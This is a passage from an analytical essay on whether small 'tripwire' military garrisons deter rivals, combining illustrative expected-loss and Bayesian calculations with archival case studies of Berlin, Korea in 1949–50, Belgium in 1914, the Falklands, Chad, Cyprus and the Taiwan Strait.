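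In his deterrence model, war comes when an aggressor concludes that the other side lacks the strength or the will to resist. Concessions make matters worse because the aggressor takes each one as a sign that it can safely demand more. The usual example is the appeasement of Hitler. His spiral model describes two states that mainly want to be safe but are caught in a self-reinforcing security dilemma. When one strengthens its border, the other responds in kind. The first knows that it meant no harm, so it concludes that the other must be hostile. Each round leaves both better armed and more afraid. People who reason this way tend to think of the outbreak of war in 1914.

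The right policy under one model is dangerous under the other, because firmness stops an aggressor but frightens a nervous neighbour, while conciliation reassures the neighbour but encourages the aggressor. Jervis thought the two camps disagreed largely about a particular rival's intentions, a question no general theory could settle. The rival's behaviour may not settle it either. Maass points out that leaders in a rivalry tend to blame hostile intent for whatever they dislike, while a real aggressor works hard to look harmless. Leaders are therefore likely to misjudge both kinds of rival.

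A spiral can start when a state fears a neighbour that seeks only its own safety, while the deterrence model fits an opportunistic rival. Neither the spiral model nor the deterrence model fits a determined rival well, because such a rival will accept the threatened war. Jervis suggested that a state unsure of its rival should prefer arms that are more useful for deterrence than for attack. A tripwire force fits that description about as well as any force of soldiers can.

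### Korea after reunification

In *The Future of Land Warfare*, the defence analyst O'Hanlon (2015) applied this reasoning to a Korea reunited under the South. He observed that China probably values North Korea as a buffer and might not welcome its disappearance. He proposed that the United States keep a small force in Korea, at some distance from the Chinese frontier. The force would be too weak to threaten China, but a Chinese invasion of the peninsula would still kill Americans. Elsewhere he has suggested that the alliance may have to decide on the future American presence even without reunification, if North Korea survives but becomes much less dangerous.

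The proposal's weakness is that American troops stationed far to the south leave a wide strip of northern Korea where China could seize a small piece of territory without meeting them. Moving them north closes that gap but reassures Beijing less. South Korean troops could guard the border, but then American soldiers would not be the first to die.

Beijing might also worry more about what could follow the force than about the force itself. A garrison comes with ports, airfields and supply depots that a larger army could use later. Altman warns that deploying a tripwire can itself be a provocation, and even a fait accompli, since the defender moves in without the rival's consent. A small force is surely less alarming than a large one, but the theory doesn't specify how much less, so experiments would have to measure the difference.

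### Choosing a force under uncertainty

A table of made-up losses shows how the choice depends on what the defender believes. Each number is the total harm to the defender, including the cost of the force, any alarm it causes, and any territory or soldiers lost.

| | Safety-seeker | Opportunist | Determined rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No force | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Tripwire | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| Large force | 6 | 4 | 8 |

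The losses follow the earlier account of the three kinds of rival. Against a determined rival, a tripwire leaves the defender slightly worse off than having none, because the defender loses the garrison along with the territory.

Suppose the defender puts the chance that its rival is a safety-seeker at 50%, an opportunist at 30% and a determined rival at 20%. The expected loss with a tripwire is (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 21) = 5.3. The next table repeats this calculation for each force under these beliefs and two other sets, with the probabilities listed in the same order.

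| Beliefs (%) | No force | Tripwire | Large force | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 | Tripwire |
| 30 / 30 / 40 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 6.2 | Large force |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 6.0 | No force |

Compared with an empty frontier, a tripwire raises the defender's payoff by 8 if the rival is an opportunist and lowers it by 1 if the rival is any other type. It is therefore worth having whenever the chance that the rival is an opportunist is above one in nine.

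The large force is a closer competitor. Under the first set of beliefs, the chance of a determined rival is 20%. If that chance rises above about 23% while the chance of an opportunist stays at 30%, the large force becomes the better choice. No intelligence service can measure a rival's intentions to within three percentage points, so the table is not a reliable way to choose between the two in a case this close.

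The result also depends on how well tripwires work, which is disputed. The loss of 2 against an opportunist would result if the garrison cost 1 and deterred nine times in ten, with a loss of 10 when it failed. With the first set of beliefs, the tripwire would have to deter an opportunist at least 73% of the time to beat the large force, but only about a third of the time to beat having no force. A sceptic could therefore accept that a tripwire is better than no force and still want to replace it with a larger one.

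### What a test reveals

A defender can revise its initial beliefs about a rival's aims. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) describe the opening moves of an international crisis as rich in signals about each side's red lines, and report some indication that these early stages are also the most likely to escalate. A garrison can make the rival's opening moves easier to interpret, because advancing against troops is riskier than advancing along an empty road.

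Suppose the defender starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that its rival is determined. When a garrison is in the way, determined rivals push through 80% of the time and others 10% of the time. Across 1,000 such frontiers, 240 of the 300 determined rivals would push through, and so would 70 of the 700 others. If the defender sees its rival push through, it should raise its estimate to 77%, because 240 of the 310 rivals that do so are determined. If the rival halts, the defender should lower its estimate to 9%, because only 60 of the 690 rivals that halt are determined.

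The garrison makes a push more informative because it discourages opportunists, who would advance much more often without it. If they pushed forward 45% of the time across an undefended line, the same push would raise the defender's belief to only 43%. With a garrison, however, the defender learns from a push only as its soldiers are killed, and perhaps after the war has begun.

A halt is much harder to interpret if the rival can wait. Suppose half of the determined rivals are patient and halt as often as rivals that are not determined, because they prefer to attack when the defender is distracted or the garrison has shrunk. One halt then lowers the defender's belief that the rival is determined from 30% to 21%, rather than to 9%. After three halts in a row the belief would be about 18%, and it would stay there however many more followed. A defender that had forgotten about patient rivals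 would put it below half of one per cent after the same three halts. If every determined rival were patient, the belief would remain at 30% after any number of halts.

Patience benefits a rival because the defender may cut its force after seeing the rival halt. Suppose the defender initially puts the chances at 40% for a safety-seeker, 30% for an opportunist and 30% for a determined rival. The large force is then the best choice in the table, with an expected loss of 6.0 against 7.3 for a tripwire. After a single halt, a defender that ignored patient rivals would prefer the tripwire, with an expected loss of 3.1 against 5.4 for the large force, and might send most of its troops home. The patient rival could then attack and inflict a loss of 21, compared with 8 before the withdrawal.

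A rival's aims can also change between tests. Maass traces how American aims grew from free trade on the Mississippi to control of New Orleans, then the annexation of Florida, and eventually the expulsion of Spain from Cuba. A government that stopped ten years ago because it wanted nothing more may since have found a reason to continue.

A halt is better evidence of limited aims when waiting hurts the rival. If the ally is arming quickly or is about to join a larger alliance, a determined rival that holds back may lose its chance for good, so fewer such rivals will hold back. A halt on a frontier where time favours the rival should change the defender's mind very little.

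## Archives: Berlin, Korea and Belgium

A defender that sees its rival halt can only guess why. Decades later, historians can sometimes read what the rival's leaders wrote and said to one another, and learn whether those leaders considered attacking and what they feared would happen if they did.

Archives can also be misleading, since governments choose which papers to release. South Korea published some of the main Soviet documents on the Korean War in 1994, after President Boris Yeltsin of Russia gave them to his South Korean counterpart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mao, Stalin Gave Kim OK to Wage War, Documents Say*. Leaders also write to persuade their readers, and they don't write down all their reasons.

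### Berlin: an attack that nobody planned

Because Soviet troops had never crossed the line, Schelling inferred that the Berlin garrison was holding the Red Army back. Poast and Reiter compared this reading with what historians have since found in Soviet and East German records. Stalin did not intend to invade West Berlin when he blockaded it in 1948, and neither did Khrushchev in the 1950s or early 1960s. Soviet and East German officials talked about keeping the East German state and its economy going, stopping the flow of people to the West, winning Western recognition of East Germany, and perhaps closing the routes into the city. They did not discuss an invasion, even as a contingency. In June 1959, during a crisis he had started, Khrushchev said privately that it was not worth pushing the West "to the wall". By the summer of 1961 the loss of refugees was threatening East Germany's survival,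 but the most belligerent remedy its leaders considered was closing the border inside Berlin. When Warsaw Pact officials discussed military matters that summer, they asked how NATO would react and whether their own forces could deter it.

Poast and Reiter conclude that the garrison deterred no attack because there was no attack to deter. That is a strong argument against a claim of immediate deterrence, in which a threat makes a government reconsider a particular attack. General deterrence works earlier. A government that assumes an attack would mean war may never ask its staff to plan one. If the garrison worked in this way, the archives might still show no sign of a planned attack.

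The lack of a plan is still evidence against the view that the garrison deterred an attack. Suppose that successful general deterrence leaves no trace of an invasion plan half the time, and that lack of interest leaves none 95% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should, after finding no plan, lower the probability of deterrence from 50% to about 34%. Armies often plan for things they don't expect to do, as the Pentagon's stack of Berlin contingency plans illustrates, so if Moscow wanted to take the city and was only afraid to, it is a little surprising to find no plan.

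Moscow did want the Allies out, however. Khrushchev threatened to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany, and according to a CIA history of the crisis, he would then have used the treaty to force the Western powers to leave. The historian Petr Luňák has argued that Khrushchev thought the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba had weakened Kennedy so much that he would have to accept unilateral Soviet action in Berlin. On this evidence, Moscow looks more like an opportunist than a rival content with what it had. But neither the blockade, the threatened treaty nor the border closure required Soviet soldiers to attack Western ones. A rival that regarded killing the garrison as too dangerous would have behaved in much the same way.

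But Soviet leaders may have been afraid of American nuclear weapons, or of war in general, and might have been just as careful if the Allies had left only a few policemen in the city. To credit the soldiers, a historian would want a document in which a Soviet or East German leader rejected a course of action because Western troops stood in the way, and the records that Poast and Reiter describe don't include one. Schelling took Berlin as proof that tripwires deter, but the case doesn't show whether the garrison helped to deter the Soviets.

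### What three American presidents wanted from their troops

Reiter's 2025 book looks at the same case from the American side. He finds that none of the Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations deployed small contingents in Europe to deter the Soviet Union through a tripwire effect. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, American officials recognised that the deaths of their soldiers might drag the country into a war it did not want, so they tried to make such deaths, and any escalation, less likely.

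The Western powers had troops in Berlin under agreements made with Moscow at the end of the Second World War, so nobody had designed the garrison as a tripwire. According to a CIA account of the crisis, Eisenhower told Khrushchev at Camp David in September 1959 that the United States did not want to keep an occupation force in Berlin forever, and agreed that the existing situation should be corrected. Eisenhower would have had little reason to say this if he had valued the garrison for committing him to defend the city.

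Kennedy's conduct is harder to classify. In a national address on 25 July 1961, he said the United States would never let the Soviet Union drive it out of Berlin, either gradually or by force. According to the CIA, he also announced that he would ask Congress for another $3.2 billion for the armed forces, about half of it for conventional weapons, ammunition and equipment, and for an increase in the Army's authorised strength from 875,000 to 1 million. The build-up gave him more ways to fight without using nuclear weapons, which supports Reiter's view that he wanted flexibility. But the public pledge reduced his flexibility, because breaking it would have hurt him badly.

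Reiter's finding is also in tension with the Truman administration's argument to Congress that divisions in Europe would leave Moscow in no doubt about American involvement. The argument does not directly contradict him, because several divisions are not a small contingent, but its reasoning was close to that of a tripwire.

His evidence is about motives, but a garrison can deter a rival whatever the reason it was put there. If Soviet leaders also thought that soldiers' deaths could pull America into a war, the garrison may have deterred them even if no American president planned it. Only Soviet papers could settle whether it did.

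### Korea: from refusal to approval

Korea is a better test, because an invasion did happen and many of the messages between its planners have survived. After Japan's defeat in 1945, Soviet troops occupied the north and American troops the south, divided at the 38th parallel. By 1949 Korea had two governments, each hoping to absorb the other. Kim Il Sung, who led the North, needed Soviet weapons and Stalin's consent to invade, and he asked for that consent at least 48 times.

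Poast and Reiter write that when Kim Il Sung first sought permission to invade the South, in March 1949, Stalin began by asking how many American troops were there. However, the Soviet record of their meeting on 5 March, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Notes of the Conversation between Comrade I.V. Stalin and a Governmental Delegation* (1949), contains no request to invade. The two sides talked mostly about loans, machinery, a railway and teachers. Kim brought up the American troops himself while asking for help with coastal defence. When Stalin asked how many there were, Kim said up to 20,000, and put the South Korean army at about 60,000.

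The request appears in the record of a 7 March conversation, which *Should We Fear This?* (Weathersby, 2002) quotes from documents in the Russian presidential archive. Stalin turned it down for three reasons. The North's army was not overwhelmingly superior to the South's. American troops were still in the South and "will interfere in case of hostilities". The attack would also break the Soviet-American agreement on the 38th parallel, giving the Americans more reason to intervene.

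The American troops therefore mattered to Stalin, though they were not his only concern. It is less clear why they mattered, because his words fit two interpretations. Poast and Reiter treat the troops as a force that shifted the local balance of power, which is plausible for 20,000 men beside an army of 60,000. But Stalin may have been thinking less about what those men could do on the battlefield than about the larger war that fighting them would bring.

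The American withdrawal frightened Stalin, which neither deterrence theorists nor Washington would have predicted. In April 1949 he told his ambassador in Pyongyang, Terentii Shtykov, that the Americans were leaving to give the South Korean army freedom of action, and that it would attack the North in June. Weathersby explains that he had completely misunderstood the situation. South Korean officials dreaded the withdrawal and begged for delays, and the American commander of the advisers training their army told them he would pull his men out if they invaded the North. Stalin ordered a Soviet naval base and two air force liaison offices in North Korea closed, to show that he had no hostile intentions and to keep the Soviet Union out of any war. He evidently thought the garrison was restraining the South, so he took its removal as preparation for an attack. A defender that shrinks its force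 to reassure a rival can apparently alarm it instead.

The last American combat units left in June and no attack came. In August Kim Il Sung argued to Shtykov that the withdrawal had made the 38th parallel meaningless. In September he proposed a smaller operation than an invasion, seizing the Ongjin peninsula on the west coast just south of the parallel.

Moscow wanted more information before it answered, so Andrei Gromyko, the deputy foreign minister, told the embassy in Pyongyang to ask whether any American troops remained in the South and what the Americans might do if the North attacked (*Telegram from Gromyko to Tunkin at the Soviet Embassy in Pyongyang*, 1949). According to *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined* (Matray, 2002), Kim Il Sung estimated that about 900 advisers and instructors remained, along with 1,500 soldiers guarding installations. Poast and Reiter give the North's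 estimate as 500 to 2,400. Kim thought the Americans might send Japanese or Chinese Nationalist troops, help from the sea and air, or put their advisers into the fighting. Tunkin reported in *Telegram from Tunkin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1949) that Kim also doubted that partisans in the South would help much.

On 24 September the Soviet leadership refused even the Ongjin operation. It expected the fighting to grow into a full war, for which the North was not ready, and thought a long war would give the Americans grounds to interfere. In an earlier draft of the decision, Gromyko and the defence minister, Nikolai Bulganin, had written that "the Americans will certainly move their troops into South Korea".

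| Date | American troops in South Korea | Stalin's decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 1949 | Up to 20,000, by Kim Il Sung's count | Refuses an invasion |
| September 1949 | 500 to 2,400, by the North's estimate | Refuses even a limited attack |
| April 1950 | A few hundred | Approves an invasion if China agrees |

The garrison had nearly gone by September 1949, but Stalin did not drop his opposition to an invasion until 1950. The withdrawal therefore cannot have been enough to cause the invasion, and Poast and Reiter do not claim that it was. But Stalin might never have agreed to it if the garrison had stayed.

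### Did Stalin doubt American will or American speed?

Kim Il Sung spent most of April 1950 in Moscow. No minutes of his talks with Stalin have been found, but a department of the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee wrote a summary, which Weathersby prints in full. Stalin told Kim that the international situation had changed. The Communists had won in China and could now spare troops for Korea, and the Americans had not dared to fight them. China had signed an alliance with the Soviet Union, which now had the atomic bomb. Information from the United States, he said, suggested that "the prevailing mood is not to interfere". The summary does not list the departure of American troops from Korea among these changes.

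Stalin also insisted on speed, so that the South Koreans and the Americans would have no time to recover from their surprise and organise resistance. Kim Il Sung assured him that the war would be over in three days and that people in the South would rise up in support. Stalin warned that he would send no Soviet troops if the Americans intervened, and he made the attack conditional on the approval of the Chinese leader, Mao Zedong.

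Poast and Reiter put most weight on the insistence on speed. In their view, Stalin thought the Americans might well want to help but would arrive too late, and the weakness of the remaining force made a quick victory possible. Weathersby puts more weight on Stalin's doubts about American will. She suspects that the information he mentioned was a secret American policy paper of December 1949 that left the Asian mainland outside the US defence perimeter. She also suspects that he got it from Donald Maclean, a British official who spied for Moscow. In an interview for American RadioWorks' *Stalin's Go-ahead*, she said that Stalin would never have approved the invasion if the United States had made clear in advance that it would defend South Korea.

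Critics offered an older version of this explanation when they accused the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, of inviting the attack with a speech. On 12 January 1950 he publicly described a defence perimeter that ran through Japan, the Ryukyu Islands and the Philippines and left out South Korea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Dean Acheson Unintentionally Encourage the Start of the Korean War?* (2026) revisited the charge in January.

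Matray found little support for the charge in the Soviet papers. Only one released document records Communist leaders discussing the speech, in a conversation on 17 January. The Soviet minister Vyacheslav Molotov called it slander, Mao wondered whether it was a smokescreen for an American occupation of Taiwan, and nobody mentioned Korea. On the same day, Kim Il Sung pleaded with Shtykov for permission to attack, without mentioning the speech. Acheson had also said that countries beyond the perimeter could look to the United Nations if they were attacked. However, a former Soviet official remembered in an interview that Stalin had studied the speech carefully and been influenced by it. A recollection from decades later is weaker evidence than the papers of the time, though those papers are far from complete.

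The broader claim that Stalin doubted American will does not depend on blaming Acheson's speech, since Weathersby's 2002 version rests on intelligence and on the American failure to act in China. The two main readings are also compatible. Stalin seems to have thought that American intervention had become unlikely, and to have wanted a quick war in case he was wrong. In the threshold model, his estimate of p had fallen, and a quick war could be expected to lower both p and C further.

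The change since September still supports Weathersby's view somewhat. In September, Soviet officials expected the Americans to intervene even though hardly any American troops were left in Korea, but by April Stalin expected them to stay out. The garrison had changed little in between, so he must have come to doubt American will mainly for other reasons. A larger force might still have deterred him by making a three-day war impossible, but that effect is separate from his doubts about American will.

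### Historians who see a different Stalin

Some historians reject the assumption that Stalin wanted to keep the Americans out of Korea. Donggil Kim argues in *Stalin's Korean U-Turn* (2011) that Stalin expected them to intervene and hoped they would. In January 1950 Mao had obliged Stalin to give up Soviet privileges in China, and Stalin distrusted him. A war between China and the United States would tie down the Americans in Asia, give the Soviet Union time to strengthen its position in Europe, and leave China more dependent on Moscow.

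The main evidence is a letter Stalin sent on 27 August 1950 to Klement Gottwald, the president of Czechoslovakia. Gottwald had asked why the Soviet Union stayed away from the UN Security Council when it voted to defend South Korea. Stalin replied that one purpose was to give the American government "a free hand" to commit more foolishness. He added that America was now distracted from Europe and that a war with China would put off a third world war. The Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?* prints the letter with opposing comments. Donggil Kim points out that North Korea was winning at the time, so Stalin had little need to make excuses. The historian William Stueck replies that Stalin was reassuring a nervous ally by pretending he had foreseen everything.

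Stueck's reading is more convincing, because Stalin's private messages before and just after the invasion suggest that he did not want the Americans to intervene. He refused to let Soviet personnel sail with the North's landing ships in case that gave Washington a pretext. On 1 July, the day after President Truman announced that he would send American forces, Stalin cabled Shtykov to ask whether the North Koreans were frightened, and urged them to finish quickly before the intervention could grow. He had no reason to fake this anxiety to his own ambassador.

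Poast and Reiter cite Donggil Kim against the idea that Acheson's speech decided the matter, but his larger argument, that Stalin wanted the United States to enter the war, would undermine their own. If Kim is right, Stalin did not need a quick victory to keep the Americans out, and the threat of American intervention would have attracted him instead of deterring him.

Matray instead portrays Stalin as acting out of weakness. In this account, Stalin worried about American intervention until the day of the attack, but he worried more that South Korea would grow strong enough to destroy the North. Washington was increasing its aid to the South in the spring of 1950, so he seemed to be running out of time. If Matray is right, Stalin was partly a frightened rival. A larger American force would have made an attack harder, but it might also have made him more anxious to act early. This would fit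 his reaction to the withdrawal in 1949, when he feared an invasion that nobody in Washington wanted.

### The forecast that failed

The Americans intervened within days, so Stalin's forecast was wrong whichever of these accounts is otherwise right. Truman feared that the fall of South Korea would encourage Communists elsewhere. Weathersby adds that the form of the attack reminded Western leaders of Hitler's invasions. The original plan called for a local clash at Ongjin, to disguise who had started the fighting, followed by a wider offensive. Four days before the invasion, Kim Il Sung reported that the South had learned of the plan, and Stalin agreed to an assault along the whole front, giving up the ambiguity that salami tactics depend on.

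The United States went to war much as a tripwire is supposed to make it do, but because of Truman's fear and the memory of Hitler, not the few hundred American advisers in South Korea. Korea is also an easy case for critics of tripwires. American officials had privately described the reduced presence as a "trip-wire", but their government had been trying since 1947 to end its commitment to protect South Korea with its own forces. Much of a small force's significance comes from its government's promise to fight, and the United States had made no such promise. Korea is good evidence that a few soldiers cannot make up for a government that appears to be leaving, but weaker evidence about a garrison whose government has publicly pledged to fight, as in Berlin.

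### Belgium in 1914

In Poast and Reiter's last case, Britain sent no troops to Belgium before July 1914. They argue that a substantial British force there would have deterred Germany and might have prevented the First World War, while a tripwire would have made no difference.

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Under General Alfred von Schlieffen's 1905 plan, it would defeat France while Russia was still mobilising, then send its armies east. The French frontier was too rugged for a quick victory, so the main attack had to go through neutral Belgium. Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke, decided to respect Dutch neutrality, which narrowed his armies' path and meant they had to capture the Belgian city of Liège and its twelve forts immediately. The Belgian chief of staff had estimated that Liège needed 60,000 defenders, but it had 25,000 when the Germans arrived.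 It fell on 17 August, two days behind the German schedule.

The evidence against a tripwire comes from what German commanders expected. Moltke assumed that Britain would enter the war to stop Germany from dominating Europe, and he planned to meet British troops in Belgium. He thought they would come too late to matter, and some of his generals looked forward to beating them. The deaths of a few British battalions would have guaranteed British entry, but the German army had already accepted that Britain would enter, and in this respect it behaved as a determined rival.

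The commanders did fear delay. Schlieffen wrote in 1912 that the march through Belgium would certainly succeed against the Belgian army alone, but would be very difficult if the British army were there. Moltke estimated that attacking France directly would lose him three months. British planners had reached similar conclusions by 1906 and regretted that they could not get their troops across the Channel in time.

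This is good evidence that a large force would have worried the generals, but much weaker evidence that it would have prevented the war. Belgium was neutral and unlikely to admit a British army in peacetime, so the counterfactual requires a different Belgian policy and probably a different diplomatic history of Europe. German planners would also have had years to respond, perhaps by returning to a route through the Netherlands. Poast and Reiter note that Belgium's decision in 1913 to enlarge its army from 180,000 to 250,000 gave Germany a reason to strike before the reform took effect. A British deployment might also have given Germany a reason to strike before it was complete.

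Even if the troops had arrived safely, three more things would have had to happen: Germany finding no acceptable substitute for its plan, Germany then restraining Austria-Hungary from attacking Serbia, and Austria-Hungary listening. If each had an 80% chance once the one before it had happened, the chance of all three would be about 51%. The argument also depends on the generals having had the final say. If Germany's civilian leaders cared more about British neutrality than the generals did and could have overruled them, a small British force might have mattered.

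This kind of counterfactual can test whether an explanation fits the attacker's own reasoning, and here the explanation fits well. But the case cannot count as a second success for denial forces, alongside Korea in 1949, because no British army was placed in Moltke's way to test his response.

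## Case comparisons: when small forces were attacked, avoided or withdrawn

The Belgian case is hypothetical because Britain never sent the soldiers, but governments have put small forces in a rival's way elsewhere. We can compare these cases by asking whether the rival could go round the force, whether it expected the defender to respond, whether it killed the defender's soldiers, and whether the defender then escalated. If tripwires work as the theory describes, a rival that cannot go round the soldiers and expects a serious response should hold back. If it attacks anyway, the soldiers' deaths should bring the defender into the war.

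### The Falklands: a war that needed no deaths

Britain kept a detachment of Royal Marines on the Falkland Islands, a South Atlantic colony that Argentina claims. The *Falkland Islands Review* (1983), the Committee of Privy Counsellors' official inquiry into the 1982 invasion, traces the detachment's history. Britain set it up in 1965 and cut it to one officer and five men in 1966. That September, 20 armed Argentines hijacked an airliner and landed it on the racecourse at Port Stanley, the islands' capital. Britain then restored the detachment to platoon strength, usually a few dozen men, and kept it at that level, although governments sometimes considered withdrawing it.

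The Marines were better suited to stopping hijackers than an army. In 1965 British intelligence officials thought the Argentine government was unlikely to attack. They worried more that an unofficial raiding party might gain a foothold and that public opinion would then push the Argentine government to support it. A platoon could perhaps stop raiders from gaining that foothold, but against the Argentine armed forces it was at most a tripwire. Two British ministers acknowledged in November 1966 that Argentina could easily occupy the islands.

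Britain also gave Argentina reasons to doubt that it would fight. In March 1967 it formally offered to give up sovereignty under certain conditions, provided the islanders' wishes were respected. In 1980 ministers explored "leaseback", under which Argentina would have gained sovereignty and leased the islands back to Britain. In 1981 the government announced it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, the navy's patrol ship in the region. The Committee of Privy Counsellors thought the announcement inadvisable but did not blame the government for the invasion. *Endurance* was still on station in April 1982, and Lord Carver, a former Chief of the Defence Staff, said the ship had not had the slightest effect.

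Argentine commanders ordered their troops to avoid killing British soldiers, hoping this would make the seizure easier for the British government to accept. When the troops landed on 2 April, the Marines fought for a few hours and killed an Argentine officer, but the governor surrendered before any Marines died. Britain sent a naval task force within days and recaptured the islands in June. The war killed about 650 Argentines and more than 250 British servicemen.

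Deterrence failed even though Britain did respond. Its response did not depend on Marines being killed, because the invasion of British territory was reason enough for Margaret Thatcher's government to fight. The Argentine orders still give the theory some support, because they suggest that the commanders expected British deaths to make a war more likely. They got round the tripwire by capturing the Marines without killing anyone, which is much easier with a few dozen men than with a battalion.

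The case is weaker evidence about defending allies, since Britain was defending its own territory. Schelling had thought few people would doubt a country's willingness to do that, but Argentina did, perhaps because the territory was a small colony 8,000 miles from Britain that British governments had offered to discuss giving away.

### How Slack sorts his cases

Slack began with 36 crises between 1945 and 1986 in which a state was considering an attack on another country and a defender tried to prevent it. He found a tripwire in 11. He counted a force as a tripwire if the defender had openly deployed at least 300 combat troops in the threatened country and the attacker could bring at least eight times as many within weeks. Advisers and covert units did not count, and the Falklands platoon would have been too small.

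He counts a defender as able to escalate if it is at least twice as powerful as the attacker, after adjusting for distance. If the two are closer in strength, the defender must have shown that it can rush forces to the region.

Eight of the 11 defenders had this capacity, and none of them faced a conventional invasion. Of the three that lacked it, Portugal lost Goa to India in 1961 and Greece failed to protect Cyprus in 1974. The third was the Soviet Union, which had a garrison in Cuba that the United States did not attack in 1979. If the two invasions had been distributed at random among the 11 cases, the chance of both involving defenders without this capacity would have been about one in 18. Slack draws no statistical conclusion from so few cases, and some of them involve the same countries.

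Every case on the list has a tripwire, so Slack can compare strong defenders with weak ones but cannot show what happens when a strong defender has no tripwire. He also counts a rival as deterred if it does anything short of openly sending its army to take and hold ground. He therefore counts shelling, blockades and proxy raids as successes for deterrence, along with Berlin in 1948, where the archives show no plan to invade. His more useful evidence comes from following particular rivals as the defender's troops arrived, moved and left.

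### Chad: the French arrive, leave and return

In 1983 Muammar Gaddafi's Libya was backing rebels against Hissène Habré's government in Chad. When Habré's army retook the northern town of Faya-Largeau on 30 July, Libya began bombing it within hours, then sent in armoured columns and recaptured it on 10 August. The United States had sent surveillance aircraft to the region and announced $25 million in aid, and Zaire had more than a thousand combat troops in Chad's capital, but neither stopped the Libyans. Slack attributes Zaire's failure to its weakness, since Libya was about ten times as powerful, but he admits that the Zairians were too far from the fighting for the case to be a direct test.

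That night the first 130 soldiers of France's Operation Manta entered Chad. Within a week about 900 men with light weapons, armoured cars and mortars were setting up a line of outposts near the 15th parallel, across the routes to the capital. France had eight combat aircraft in the country, while Libya had used about 80 in its assault on Faya-Largeau. A French envoy told Gaddafi that any advance south of the line would mean war. Libya stopped its air strikes near the line on 12 August, and its ground forces did not approach the French for the rest of the operation.

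In January 1984 a rebel column got round the French line by moving south along the border with Niger, and overran an outpost that held only Chadian troops. French aircraft pursued and destroyed the column, but one pilot died, the first French death of the operation. France responded by moving its line 100 kilometres north and sending seven more combat aircraft, but it did not attack Libya.

France and Libya then agreed to withdraw together. The French had left by November 1984, but between 4,000 and 7,000 Libyan soldiers stayed in the north. President François Mitterrand warned that France would return if Libyan-backed forces crossed the line, and France kept troops in the neighbouring Central African Republic. Libya attacked across the line anyway in February 1986. France bombed a Libyan runway and sent another 600 men, and Libya again kept its army out of the area the French protected.

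Slack infers that the troops restrained Libya, because its behaviour changed each time the French came or went, while the balance of power and France's interests stayed much the same. This is the strongest evidence he offers for tripwires, but it rests on Libya's actions rather than records of its reasoning. The Libyans had already paused at Faya-Largeau before the French arrived, though apparently to bring up reinforcements. At its peak, the French force was as large as Slack's definition of a tripwire allows, with Libya's advantage down to 8:1, but Libya had changed course when the force was far smaller.

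The success was also partial, because the French force deterred a further advance but did not make Libya withdraw from the north. When Habré's army later began to win there, Libya struck targets where French troops were present. Gaddafi now had much more to lose by holding back, so a risk he had previously avoided may have seemed worth taking.

### Cyprus: two garrisons on one island

On 15 July 1974 Greece's military rulers backed a coup in Cyprus that seemed likely to unite the island with Greece. Turkey had 650 soldiers there under a treaty, but the plotters could overthrow the government without attacking them. Turkey invaded five days later.

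Greece had 950 soldiers on Cyprus, which Slack classes as a tripwire without the capacity to escalate. Turkey was more than four times as powerful as Greece by his measure, and Cyprus was 40 miles from the Turkish coast but at the limit of Greek fighters' range. Turkish aircraft bombed the Greek camp in their first strikes. Turkish leaders expected Greece to send help, and their air force sank a Turkish destroyer while hunting for a Greek convoy that did not exist. The leaders chose to invade because they were confident that they could stop any reinforcements and win a wider war.

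A second Turkish offensive in August killed about 100 of the Greek soldiers, more than a tenth of the contingent. By then, Greece's generals had blocked or delayed orders to attack the Turkish forces and had removed Dimitrios Ioannides, the junta leader who wanted war. His civilian successor, Konstantinos Karamanlis, blamed the crisis on the old regime. He asked Britain to provide air cover for a relief convoy. After Britain refused, he took Greece out of NATO's military structure but did not declare war.

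This supports Slack's view that a tripwire needs stronger forces behind it, but weakens his view that nationalism constrains a government. Slack answers that the junta's collapse gave Karamanlis an unusually convenient scapegoat. That is a fair point, though many leaders facing a hopeless war could probably find some excuse to avoid it.

The Turks treated British soldiers differently. On 23 July Turkish armour gathered near Nicosia airport, which United Nations troops had occupied. Britain reinforced them with 777 soldiers from its bases on the island. The Turkish prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, said his aircraft would strike the UN troops but avoid the British ones. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, replied that British fighters would shoot down the aircraft, and Ecevit backed down within 90 minutes.

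Slack attributes the contrast to Britain's greater ability to send reinforcements. The comparison is imperfect, because the two garrisons were protecting things of very different value to Turkey. The Greek soldiers were defending territory that Turkey wanted, whereas Turkey had already damaged the airport's runway and controlled the roads to it. The British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, wanted to put British and UN troops in the path of the next Turkish advance, which would have been a harder test of deterrence. The United States would not support him, and Turkey went on to take 38% of the island while ordering its troops to avoid British areas.

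### Taiwan: ships that came and went

Slack dates the American tripwire at Taiwan to June 1950, when President Truman ordered the US Seventh Fleet into the strait two days after North Korea invaded the South. By 1954 the regular patrol was four destroyers, with only one or two active in the strait at a time, while China had about 450,000 troops in the region. Slack excludes about 800 American military advisers from his count. He codes both 1950 and 1954 as successes because China did not invade Taiwan. He concedes that in 1950 the Korean War began and the fleet arrived at almost the same time, so comparing China's behaviour before and after cannot separate their effects.

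The Dachen Islands provide a better test. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held them, but the United States had not promised to defend them, and its ships visited only occasionally. Mao wanted the islands but repeatedly told his commanders not to attack while American forces were nearby. On 21 August 1954 he wrote that they could begin "only after verifying that there are no US ships or planes present". The presence of American ships delayed assaults planned for early September and 20 December. In January 1955, once the ships had gone, 10,000 Chinese soldiers took the neighbouring island of Yijiangshan in two hours. The Nationalists abandoned the Dachens the next month.

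Historians have found no such document for Berlin. In this case, Mao put off an attack because particular foreign forces were in the way. The American nuclear arsenal and the general danger of war were present throughout, so they cannot easily explain why his timetable followed the movements of a few ships. But the visits protected the islands for only about four months. Slack concludes that a tripwire that comes and goes can delay an attack without preventing it.

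The destroyers were also an unusual tripwire. They could not have stopped an invasion of Taiwan alone, but American carriers could reach the strait quickly, and a Chinese fleet of mostly small vessels would have had to cross about 100 miles of water. China may have feared a failed invasion as much as the consequences of killing American sailors.

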